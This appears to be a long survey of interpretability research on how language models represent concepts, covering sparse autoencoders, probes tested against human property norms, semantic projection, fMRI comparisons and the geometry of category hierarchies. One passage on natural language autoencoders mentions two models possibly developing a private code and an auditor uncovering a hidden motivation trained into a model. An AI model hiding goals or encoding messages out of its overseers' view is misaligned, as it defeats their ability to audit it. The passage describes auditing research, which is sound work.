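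Grindrod takes this point from Patrick Leask and colleagues, who compared dictionaries of different sizes in 2025. They found that small dictionaries were incomplete, lacking features that would have improved their reconstructions. The features in large dictionaries were often not basic, because they could be broken down into those of smaller ones. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not find one privileged set of features. Grindrod considers the argument preliminary because it rests on very few SAEs. Still, dictionaries have since grown to as many as 34 million features, far more than there are words, which leaves little pressure to find what words have in common.

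### Changing only the random start

A list that depends on the random numbers used to start training is harder to defend than one that depends on size, because researchers choose the size deliberately.

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed and fitted an SAE to each. For every feature in one SAE, they found the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with it across 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons in the same way. The Arabic feature and a feature for DNA sequences had counterparts at 0.91 and 0.92. They took this as evidence that features exist beyond a single model, although half of the features had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.72.

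In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose ran a stricter test, changing only the SAE's random starting weights and keeping the language model and training data the same. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent across runs than those with a top-k rule. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a practical way to break down activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

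The other 70% could still be real features. If a model has millions of features and the dictionary has room for only 131,000, two runs could find different real ones. The list for a given occurrence of "cat" would then be a sample of its active features, and a different run would give a different sample.

Xiangchen Song and colleagues replied that the inconsistency is partly avoidable. With a suitable design, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched directions of different top-k dictionaries, where 1 means identical directions. An average can be this high even if a minority of features have no match, so this result conflicts less with the 30% than it appears to. Agreement between runs also doesn't rule out a shared bias. If the sparsity penalty always favours a single feature for "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square", every run may learn the single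 feature.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

An SAE could also find patterns that come from the text rather than from what the model learned. To check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight table in their transformer, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

The shuffled network still yielded features. Many responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature", and others to seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or mathematical text. When Claude predicted activations from explanations, the median score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one, because a feature that is active on the word "file" is very easy to explain, and the explanation predicts its activations almost perfectly.

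The other tests did distinguish the trained network from the shuffled one. The human scorer preferred the trained network's features, and Claude did no better than chance at judging which next tokens the shuffled network's features promote.

A feature that is active only on "cat" could exist in a network that has learned nothing about cats, because every token has its own word embedding from the start. The feature at layer 12 that promotes "feline" is better evidence of learning, because "feline" looks nothing like "cat" and the model can have learned the connection only from text.

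### Can the method be repaired?

*Matryoshka SAEs*, named after the Russian dolls, try to fix absorption and composition. Grindrod describes how they work. The dictionary has several groups of features, for instance five, and training measures the error of several reconstructions at once. One uses only group 1, the next uses groups 1 and 2, and so on up to all five:

loss = ‖**x** − **x**′₁‖² + ‖**x** − **x**′₁₋₂‖² + … + ‖**x** − **x**′₁₋₅‖²

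Every reconstruction uses the features in group 1, so they have to be useful for many texts. If "women's names" is in group 1 and "Lily" is in group 4, training now penalizes leaving "women's names" inactive on the word "Lily", because the first three reconstructions can't use the "Lily" feature instead.

Tests show that this reduces both problems. But general features are not necessarily basic components of meaning. Grindrod looked at 25 features of a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and the most general group included forms of the verb "to be", mathematical notation and database terms. These are common in the training text, much like the strongest features of word2vec, but they would do little to help describe a cat.

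Another response is to examine what a feature does instead of relying on its label. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat each feature as a pair of directions, one that the encoder reads and one that the decoder writes. Multiplying the reading direction by each word embedding shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature, and multiplying the writing direction by each output vector shows which next tokens it promotes. This method doesn't need example texts or a language model to write explanations.

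A feature counts as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. One feature that passes promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". On average across layers, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B pass on the output side. These shares depend on the thresholds, which were chosen by inspecting examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features pass on the output side in early layers, but over half do at the last layer. The pattern is reversed on the input side, so early features mostly recognize tokens and late ones mostly predict them.

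To check these results, Liu and Deng compared the effect of removing semantic features with the effect of removing other features of the same strength. In at least 88% of pairs, removing the semantic feature had a larger effect on the score of its associated token. Features that fail the test may still do something else, such as change which tokens the next layer attends to.

Some of the features that pass are only loosely semantic. For example, one promotes "Ex", "ex", "exh" and "EXC", which are spelled similarly but share no meaning. The method describes what each feature does more objectively, but it starts from a finished dictionary, so a dictionary with a different size or random start would still give it different features to describe.

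### Do the features beat a plain probe?

If SAEs find the units in which a model represents concepts, those units should make concepts easier to detect. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this under conditions that are hard for ordinary probes: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Probes on SAE features sometimes outperformed standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

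That result weakens the claim that SAEs find a model's natural units, but it matters less for their use in exploration. A probe needs labelled examples of a property, so researchers must already suspect the property is there. An SAE can suggest what to look for, as it did with base64 that encodes ordinary text. When researchers know what they want to detect, a probe is simpler and usually at least as good.

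### Describing an activation in sentences

Even a perfect dictionary would describe an activation only as a list of separate entries with strengths. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) replaces the list with ordinary text.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall shape as an SAE. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation **h** and writes a description z. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following as small as possible, on average:

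‖**h** − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that **h** comes from. They first practise on summaries of texts written by another Claude model, which already lets them account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, and this raises the figure to between 60% and 80%.

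Unlike a dictionary of features, sentences can express how things are related. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line indicated a plan to finish with "rabbit". An SAE might show that a rabbit feature is active, but someone would have to work out that the feature relates to a future rhyme.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

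But the descriptions are often wrong about details. For the couplet, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specifics, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning this way, so the researchers used other methods to confirm the cases they considered important.

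The description isn't unique either. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so it can describe the same activation in different ways. Those descriptions may have the same meaning, which is harder to achieve with a fixed dictionary. Their style still reflects the summaries used at the start.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a test in which an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. However, NLAs take a lot of compute to run because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe.

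Anthropic has nevertheless used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began, and they suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native speaker of English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

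## Does a model's "cat" contain what people know about cats?

An SAE finds features in a model's activations, which researchers then have to name. Psychologists instead start by asking people what they know about cats, ducks or spoons. The answers form datasets called *property norms*, which researchers can use as a checklist for a model.

The McRae norms of 2005 are a standard set of properties that people list for nouns. About 725 students received booklets of nouns, with ten blank lines under each, and wrote down as many properties as they could. In *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, Antal and de Almeida (2026) review this dataset and others like it. They point out that only about 30 people saw each noun, and that the norms include a property only if at least five of them gave it.

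The result is a large version of the cat table, with 541 nouns and 2,526 properties, and hundreds of people chose the columns instead of one theorist. Each cell gives the number of people who named that property for that noun. *Domain Embeddings for Generating Complex Descriptions of Concepts in Italian Language* (2024) reprints the entry for "duck", which has fifteen properties. Ducks waddle, quack, swim, fly, migrate and lay eggs. They have feathers, webbed feet, a beak and wings. They live in water and in ponds, people hunt them, and they are birds and animals.

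For other norms, researchers choose the properties in advance and have people rate words on each one. Binder and colleagues published norms of this kind in 2016, using the 65 properties whose ratings Turton and his co-authors later predicted from BERT.

People know much more than they write down. Most people list a long neck for giraffes and swans and little else, but when asked, they agree that ducks, beer bottles and cellos have long necks too. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) tried to recover this unlisted knowledge in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*. People listed properties for 786 nouns, and a language model then judged which of about 8,200 properties applied to each noun, nearly 6.5 million pairs in all. GPT-4o rechecked every pair that the first model accepted. The average number of properties per noun rose from about 20 to about 700.

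The longer lists seem to be better. The researchers picked 1,424 cases in which the short and long lists gave different answers about which of two things was more like a third. In 86% of these cases, the majority of the 31 participants agreed with the long lists. Testing language models against the long lists is risky, though, because language models filled in most of the entries.

The human lists also depend on researchers' choices, so there is no single list of what people know about cats, just as there is no single SAE dictionary. Some people write "is furry" and others "is hairy", and researchers have to decide whether these are one property or two. Many researchers delete "is an animal" because they don't count categories as properties. The CSLB norms, a similar set with 638 nouns, include properties listed by at least two people, while the McRae norms include only those listed by at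 least five.

### Testing a probe on new words

A probe for "furry" can be as simple as a weighted sum of the numbers in a word's vector **x**:

furry(**x**) = **w** · **x** + b

Training chooses **w** and b so that the result comes as close as possible to what people said about the training words. The researchers then apply the same sum to words left out of training. They usually split the nouns into ten groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every noun has been tested once. When "cat" is in the test group, the probe must predict that cats are furry from what it learned about dogs, rabbits and spoons.

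*Feature2Vec* (2019) describes a test in the opposite direction, from properties to words. The method learns a vector for each property, then averages the vectors of a new word's properties to guess the word's own vector. For "unicorn", it might combine all the properties of a horse with being white, having a horn and being fantastical. The guess is good if the real vector for "unicorn" is among the vectors closest to it.

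Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, ran the usual test on BERT's stored word embeddings. For each noun in the McRae norms, they took the ten properties with the highest predictions and compared them with the human list. Their score, F1, takes into account both how many of the ten are right and how much of the list they cover. If four of the ten are right and the list has 13 properties, then

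F1 = 2 × 4 / (10 + 13) ≈ 0.35

The embeddings scored 0.25, or roughly three correct properties out of ten.

This score is low, but the test is nearly impossible to do well on. Even when the researchers replaced each noun's embedding with its own row of the norms, which contains the answers, the probe's score rose only to 0.27. One reason is that 67% of the properties are each listed for only one noun. If people list "meows" only for "cat", and "cat" is in the test group, no training word has that property, so the probe can't learn to predict it.

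### Right answers for the wrong reasons

High scores can also mislead, because a powerful probe may learn the task with little help from the model's vectors. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give every word a random label, say 3 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The model's vectors can't encode these labels, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang prefer probes with high *selectivity*, which do well on the real task and badly on this control task. A score of 95% on the real task is not impressive if the probe also gets 90% of the random labels right. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a summary of the same work, warns that probes made from complex neural networks can memorise a large number of labels.

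Testing on new words prevents this kind of memorising, because a probe can't learn the random label of a word that wasn't in its training data. But the probe can still infer a property from a word's category. Cats, dogs and rabbits have similar vectors, and all three are furry. A probe that detects something like "mammal" can predict "furry" for every mammal and will usually be right, even if the vectors encode nothing about fur. The probe that Herasimchyk and her co-authors used could hardly avoid this, because it first compressed each embedding into 25 numbers, too few to give each of the 2,526 properties a separate direction, and then predicted all the properties from those numbers.

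To find out what a score means, Herasimchyk and colleagues trained the same probe on fake norms.

| What the probe had to predict | McRae norms (F1) | Binder norms (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| real properties or ratings | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| shuffled properties or ratings | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| differences in word length | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the shuffled McRae norms, each noun kept its number of properties but got random ones, and the probe still scored 0.10. The third row replaces each rating with the difference in length between the word and the property's name, so "cat" gets a 2 for "taste". The probe predicted these meaningless values almost as well as the real ratings, and the researchers suspect this is because so many of the values are tied. The order of the 62 properties they used is also the same for all words of the same length, so a probe can do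 well by giving many words nearly the same answer.

Another measure does separate the real ratings from the fake ones. The researchers took the ten words closest to "cat" in the norms and counted how many were also among the closest to the probe's prediction for "cat". Across all words in the Binder norms, the overlap was 56% for the real ratings, 30% for word lengths and 19% for random numbers. They conclude that the embeddings and the norms group similar words in similar ways, but that this is no evidence that the embeddings encode individual properties.

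One of their controls supports this conclusion less than it seems to. They gave every noun random categories, so that a raven might be a fruit, a musical instrument and a building, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. But each noun kept all its other properties, and categories are a small part of most lists (two of the fifteen for "duck"), so the score could not have dropped very far. The study also covers only BERT's stored embeddings, not its later layers.

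A more direct check uses words for which the category gives the wrong answer. The usual norms don't record which things lack a property, so Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, asked people to confirm this. They then tried to identify each property with a trained classifier and with the overall similarity between word vectors. If only the classifier succeeds, the vectors probably contain information about the property itself. By this test, word embeddings captured properties such as "dangerous", which affect how things interact, but not colours. Sommerauer and Fokkens call these results preliminary.

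### A line from "small" to "large"

Both problems become less serious if there is no probe to train. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Projection*, drew a line from "small" to "large" through a space of word embeddings and measured where each animal falls along it:

size(cat) = **v**(cat) · (**v**(large) − **v**(small))

For example, using invented numbers, suppose "small" is at (0.9, 0.3) and "large" is at (0.3, 0.9). The line from "small" to "large" then has the direction (−0.6, 0.6). "Cat" at (0.7, 0.4) scores −0.18 and "horse" at (0.5, 0.7) scores 0.12, which correctly ranks the horse as larger. In the study, the size line was the average of nine lines, from each of "small", "little" and "tiny" to each of "large", "big" and "huge".

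The method uses no human ratings, so it can't learn the task from them. It also compares animals only with other animals, so knowing that a cat is an animal doesn't help place it. Narrower categories might still help, since most birds are smaller than most mammals.

Grand and his co-authors tested 52 pairs of a category and a property, such as animals by size, sports by danger and first names by gender. For each pair, 25 people rated the items from 0 to 100. The median correlation between the items' positions on the line and their average human ratings was 0.47, and 25 pairs had correlations above 0.5. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender but −0.15 for cities by cost. The method predicted ratings of gender and danger in every category where the researchers tried them, but it predicted ratings of intelligence only in some. It also predicted ratings of animals' size, so text does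 carry some information about how things look.

The line needs both ends, since the median correlation dropped to 0.18 with only the "large" end and to 0 with only the "small" end. "Large" and "small" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors probably share a lot that is unrelated to size, and subtracting one vector from the other removes it.

A few extreme cases, such as whales and mice, might have produced most of the match. To check, the researchers removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 31 pairs with significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50. The correlation between people's own ratings also fell, from 0.80 to 0.66, so the method's drop was about what one would expect.

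### Reading a concept from its definition

Word embeddings mix all the senses of a word, and even in context, the vector at "cat" may partly reflect the word's spelling. The reverse-dictionary method avoids both problems by giving a language model a definition and examining its activations just before it names the thing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this with 15 open models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. Their prompt has 24 examples, each with a description, an arrow and a word, followed by a description of a new object and a final arrow. The vector at the final arrow represents the new object before its name appears.

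The researchers trained probes on these vectors to predict 3,645 yes-or-no properties, such as living under water, which is true of jellyfish and false of butterflies. On objects outside the training set, the average F1 was about 0.80. The average AUC was about 0.96, which means that a probe scored a random object with the property higher than a random object without it about 96% of the time. These figures are not comparable with the 0.25 for BERT's embeddings, because each probe here predicts one property for many objects instead of picking ten properties out of thousands for each word.

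Categories and encyclopedic facts were easier to predict than visual and other perceptual properties. The probes may still have relied on categories, because anything that identifies a fish also predicts that it lives under water. Definitions were not essential for this test either, since vectors from a prompt in which the model repeated words also did fairly well, although they were worse at sorting objects into categories.

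In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, the same group (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) then used the 52 pairs from the study of lines. They worked mainly with LLaMA3-70B, a large open model from Meta. To place animals by size, they showed the model two examples, the smallest and the largest animal, then asked for the size of each of the others. The line ran from the vector for the smallest animal to the vector for the largest. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, and the correlation exceeded 0.5 for 48 of the 52 pairs. It was weakest for clothing by age.

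This is a large improvement on 0.47, but LLaMA3-70B, unlike a word embedding, receives the question first and can compute a vector that suits it. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can compute how big cats are compared with other animals, but weaker evidence that any information about size is active whenever the model processes "cat".

The vectors did less well when nobody specified the property. In one test, people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The model's vectors predicted 52% of these choices. Random guessing would predict 33%, and people disagree enough that no method could predict much more than 68%. Errors were most common where people had relied mainly on colour or texture.

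### Smell, touch and movement

Models did poorly on colour in two of these studies, and Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how far the weakness extends. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, they asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the answers with those of thousands of people. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant or exciting something is, are not directly about the body. Six measure how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, such as smell or touch, and five are about actions with a part of the body, such as the hands or legs.

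For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 cases for the general scales, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of the sense and movement cases involved GPT-4. This suggests that text gives a model a good idea of how pleasant cats are, but a poorer idea of how they smell or how people use their hands when interacting with them.

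GPT-4 had trained on images, unlike the earlier GPT-3.5. Its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on the scales most closely related to vision in human ratings. How closely a scale is related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in these improvements. Google's Gemini, which had trained on images, showed the same pattern relative to the text-only PaLM, but the relation to vision accounted for only 26% of the variation. The models in each pair differ in much more than training on images, so these comparisons can't isolate its effect. Still, it isn't obvious why greater size or more text would help most on the scales related to vision. Performance on touch also improved, perhaps because people can see so many of the things they can touch.

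The results were weakest for movement. The researchers suggest that people may rarely describe it in writing, or that knowledge of it may depend more on having a body. People face some of the same limits. Those born blind learn about colour largely by inference, and their knowledge of it differs markedly from that of sighted people. The philosophical debate about grounding includes the question of whether a concept learned without the senses is incomplete or merely different.

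### What comes to mind and what a model can say when asked

All four of these models are now old, and their text ratings provide little direct evidence about features. Newer models still do best when someone names the property. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89. Larger models generally did better.

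In another experiment, the models listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, as people had done in an earlier study. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and mere association with another word. For "art", a painting would belong to the first kind and a feeling of awe to the second. They checked whether models and people used the same kinds of answer for the same nouns. No model had an average correlation above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably better. All the models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

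The gap concerns the mix of properties rather than their truth, so a model could give four correct answers about every noun and still score badly. The nouns were also abstract, and the gap for "cat" might be smaller. But the two experiments show the same contrast as the duck's long neck. What people list differs from what they know, and models match people much better on what they know. Chlapanis and colleagues also found SAE features in Google's Gemma models that track dimensions such as "social", so the models' activations do seem to contain some of the information that the models underuse in their lists.

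### Comparing vectors with the brain

Brain scans allow a comparison that doesn't depend on what people choose to say. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used recordings from three people who had looked at 8,740 pictures of 720 objects in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow. For each small region v, they fitted a weighted sum that predicts its activity from the vector **h** that LLaMA3-70B had computed from the object's definition:

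activity in v ≈ **h** · **w** + b

They tested these sums on objects they had left out. The predictions were significantly better than chance across much of the visual cortex and beyond it, although the people had seen pictures and the model had read only text. Ordinary word embeddings explained little beyond what the model's vectors explained.

A match like this shows that the vectors contain information about differences between objects that also affect the brain's response, but not that the model and brain have the same features. As with word2vec, rotating all the vectors together changes neither the predictions nor the fitting penalty on the size of **w**, so we can't use the fit to determine whether any particular direction in the model stands for "furry".

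The predictions were especially good in regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places, so here too a vector that identified only an object's broad category might predict much of the activity. The model could also match the brain simply because both reflect the same world, in which cats resemble dogs more than they resemble spoons.

The researchers also compared the model's vectors with a set of 66 numbers per object, which others had derived from over four million human choices of the odd one out. The two explained much of the same brain activity, mostly in higher visual areas. But in the early visual areas V1 and V2, which process simpler aspects of an image, the numbers based on human choices explained more activity that the model's vectors did not. When the researchers predicted the 66 numbers from the model's vectors, the largest gaps were again in colour, followed by texture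 and shape.

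## How does a model represent that a cat is a mammal and an animal?

Some facts about cats imply others, so a probe can predict that cats are furry from the fact that they are mammals. Every cat is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, but not the reverse. A flat list of active features doesn't represent this order. If the cat table had columns for "mammal" and "animal", its layout would allow a word to have a 1 for mammal and a 0 for animal.

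The order also matters for changing a model's output. Suppose researchers add a vector meant to make the next word more likely to be an animal. If the vector also raises the probability of "dog" relative to "sparrow", it represents some mixture of animal and mammal.

### The broader concept plus a refinement

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) turn this requirement into a definition in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Their earlier work covered concepts with a natural opposite, such as male and female. "Animal" has no natural opposite, since no word differs from "cat" only in not being an animal.

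As before, they look at the last step of a model, where the vector for the text so far meets the output vector **g** of each possible next word. Adding a vector **a** to the text's vector changes the log odds between two words by

**a** · (**g**(word 1) − **g**(word 2))

If **a** stands for "animal", this change must be zero for any two animals. All animal words must therefore have the same product with **a**, which makes "cat" exactly as much an animal as "dog". All other words must share a lower product, which can be set to zero by choosing a suitable origin. Park and colleagues then choose the length of **a** so that its product with any animal word equals the squared length of **a**.

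Four dimensions are enough for a small example:

- animal (1, 0, 0, 0)
- mammal (1, 1, 0, 0)
- bird (1, 0, 1, 0)
- cat (1, 1, 0, 1)

| Word | Output vector | × animal | × mammal | × bird | × cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| "dog" | (1, 1, −1, −2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "sparrow" | (1, −1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "table" | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Illustrative only: invented vectors, not taken from a model. The last four columns give the product of each word's output vector with each concept's vector.*

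Dividing each column by the squared length of its concept's vector (1, 2, 2 and 3) gives the ones and zeros of a flat table. The vectors also encode the hierarchy of concepts. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a refinement, (0, 1, 0, 0), and the cat vector is the mammal vector plus another, (0, 0, 0, 1). Each refinement is at right angles to the broader concept's vector.

Park and colleagues proved that the animal vector and the refinement from animal to mammal must have an inner product of zero whenever vectors with the required effects exist. The refinement separates mammals from other animals, since its inner product is 1 with "cat" and −1 with "sparrow". Adding the animal vector must not affect that distinction, and it would if the two vectors had a nonzero inner product.

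They also proved that the vectors for siblings such as mammal, bird and fish form a triangle if a model can give the three any mix of probabilities. Such a model must be able to make fish more likely without changing the odds between mammal and bird, and no direction does this if the three vectors lie on one line. Four siblings form a tetrahedron, and the general name for such a shape is a simplex. The differences between siblings are at right angles to the animal vector, as (0, −1, 1, 0) is in the example.

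This arrangement would help explain why sparse autoencoders have trouble with hierarchies. The animal and mammal vectors in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so features for both would overlap heavily. Feature absorption can remove one of them from the list of active features. Park and colleagues suggest looking instead for "animal" and the refinements, since these don't overlap.

### The test on WordNet

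WordNet is a hand-built database that arranges the senses of English words from general to specific. Park and colleagues used it to estimate vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories in Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. They first whitened the output vectors, stretching the space until the vectors for the whole vocabulary spread equally in every direction. The right angles disappear without this step.

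For each category, the researchers fitted a vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. Members should score 1 and other words 0. The unseen members scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the unseen members also scored close to 0.

Next they added the direction that leads from "plant" to "animal". This raised the log odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.1 on average, and changed the log odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by an average of only −0.06. However, the changes for reptile and mammal words had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for a typical pair still changed by a factor of about three, up or down. This means the model does not represent "cat" and "lizard" as animals to exactly the same degree. They had also fitted these vectors to the same words they tested, which biases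 the results in favour of their theory.

Finally, they measured the cosine of the angle between each category's vector and the step from that vector to a narrower category's vector. It was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy, and they found the same for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B.

### Right angles that come for free

Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically overlap by only 0.02, which puts them nearly at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* therefore repeated the analysis with five categories of random objects, which also produced right angles and simplices. So did animal categories when random numbers replaced the model's trained output vectors. Words for joy came out nearly at right angles to words for sadness, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. The theory doesn't strictly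 require that, since some texts make words for both more likely. Whitening also makes right angles more likely because it pushes the vocabulary's vectors apart. If there were as many dimensions as words, it could put all the vectors at exact right angles to each other.

The method of estimating the vectors can also produce right angles. Take six unrelated words whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Call all six "bleggs" and the first three "lants", two of the critique's nonsense names, and represent each category by the average of its words. Then

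- blegg · blegg = 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6
- lant · blegg = 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 1/6

The step from blegg to lant therefore has a product of 1/6 − 1/6 = 0 with blegg, so the two are at an exact right angle. This happens only because every lant is also a blegg. Park and colleagues give much the same explanation for why their shuffled vectors passed the test when they used all the words.

One of their controls replaced each category's true parent with a random one, and the cosine moved far from 0. This proves very little, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. The product of a child **c** with an unrelated parent **r** is about zero, so

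(**c** − **r**) · **r** ≈ −**r** · **r**

which is always negative. If the two vectors have the same length, the cosine is about −0.71, whatever the words mean.

In a much better control, the researchers picked 70% of the words independently for each category, so about 30% of a child's words were missing from its parent's list. If the words are unrelated and the parent has twice as many as the child, the calculation with averages now gives a cosine of −0.24. The shuffled vectors did move away from 0 in this test, while the real ones stayed close to it. Mammal words missing from the animal list evidently still resemble the words on it.

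The similarity between sibling categories, such as "mammal" and "bird", is better evidence for a shared animal component than any of the right angles. These two categories have no members in common, so shared words can't make their vectors similar. Their vectors are similar in the real model, as the theory predicts if both contain the animal vector, and siblings are generally more alike than distant categories. After shuffling, sibling vectors are nearly at right angles.

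*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the vectors for parent and child categories have an average cosine of 0.72, and that the step between them is at right angles to the parent at every layer. The same caution applies here, because even nonsense categories can produce both results if a parent's vector averages over its children's examples. "Blegg" and "lant", for example, have a cosine of 0.71.

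### A taxonomy from word counts

Nava and Wyart explain how a model could acquire this geometry without any mechanism for hierarchies. They assume that words occur near each other more often the closer they are in WordNet, and counts from Wikipedia confirm this on average. The association between two words, measured as in the simplified theory of word2vec, falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps d between them:

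association = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

This gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 for two steps and almost nothing beyond that.

One of their examples is a tree of seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Filling in the table of associations with the formula and splitting it into independent patterns gives these strengths:

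| Strength | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | all seven words together |
| 2.7 | plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish |
| 1.8 | flower against tree |
| 1.8 | bird against fish |
| 1.7 | organism against the four most specific words |

The two remaining patterns are weaker. The strength of "bird against fish" is a word's association with itself minus its association with its sibling, 1.97 − 0.17. "Plants against animals" is stronger because the associations within each branch, such as the 0.57 between "animal" and "bird", add to it. Nava and Wyart proved that in any regular tree of this kind, the main splits get weaker from coarse to fine. Since word2vec learns the strongest patterns first, it should separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

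The vector for "bird" is then the sum of a vector for what all organisms share, one for what separates animals from plants, and one for what separates birds from fish. This is close to Park's description of a concept as a broader concept plus refinements. The fifth pattern also carries some information about which words are more general. Distance alone does not provide this, because the distance between "bird" and "animal" is the same in both directions.

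To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting words. They calculated word2vec-style vectors directly from the Wikipedia counts and compared the strongest patterns in these vectors with the predicted ones. They made the same comparison for Gemma 2B's output vectors. In both cases the match was clearly better than after shuffling, even when they only swapped vectors among the 15 words of the same tree. Swapping within a tree keeps the same vectors and the same angles between them, so the tendency of high-dimensional vectors to be nearly perpendicular can't explain the difference.

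They then applied Park's test, with independent 70% samples, to vectors built from the formula alone. The steps from parent to child were again nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to the parent, even though the associations were perfectly regular. So the geometry that Park and colleagues found is not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The two accounts are compatible, since the formula offers a possible explanation for the geometry that Park and colleagues describe.

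But word counts may not fully explain the patterns in large models. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the predicted patterns were stronger than in the shuffled baselines but much weaker than in the output vectors. The study also left out ambiguous words. Hu and colleagues compared how different models arrange words relative to one another and concluded that co-occurrence alone can't explain the similarity between models.

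### From child to parent in the middle layers

Output vectors exist only for single tokens and are the same in every sentence. Sakata and colleagues instead studied the middle layers of two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They included names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". Their hierarchies covered places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. They kept only the facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test.

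For each level of each hierarchy, they approximated the model's computation by a table of weights W and a constant vector **b**:

parent ≈ W · child + **b**

Running this map backwards from the vector for "Japan" gives a direction for things in Japan. The researchers can then compare this direction with the vector for "Osaka". The map worked best when they restricted it to 150 to 250 of the model's several thousand dimensions.

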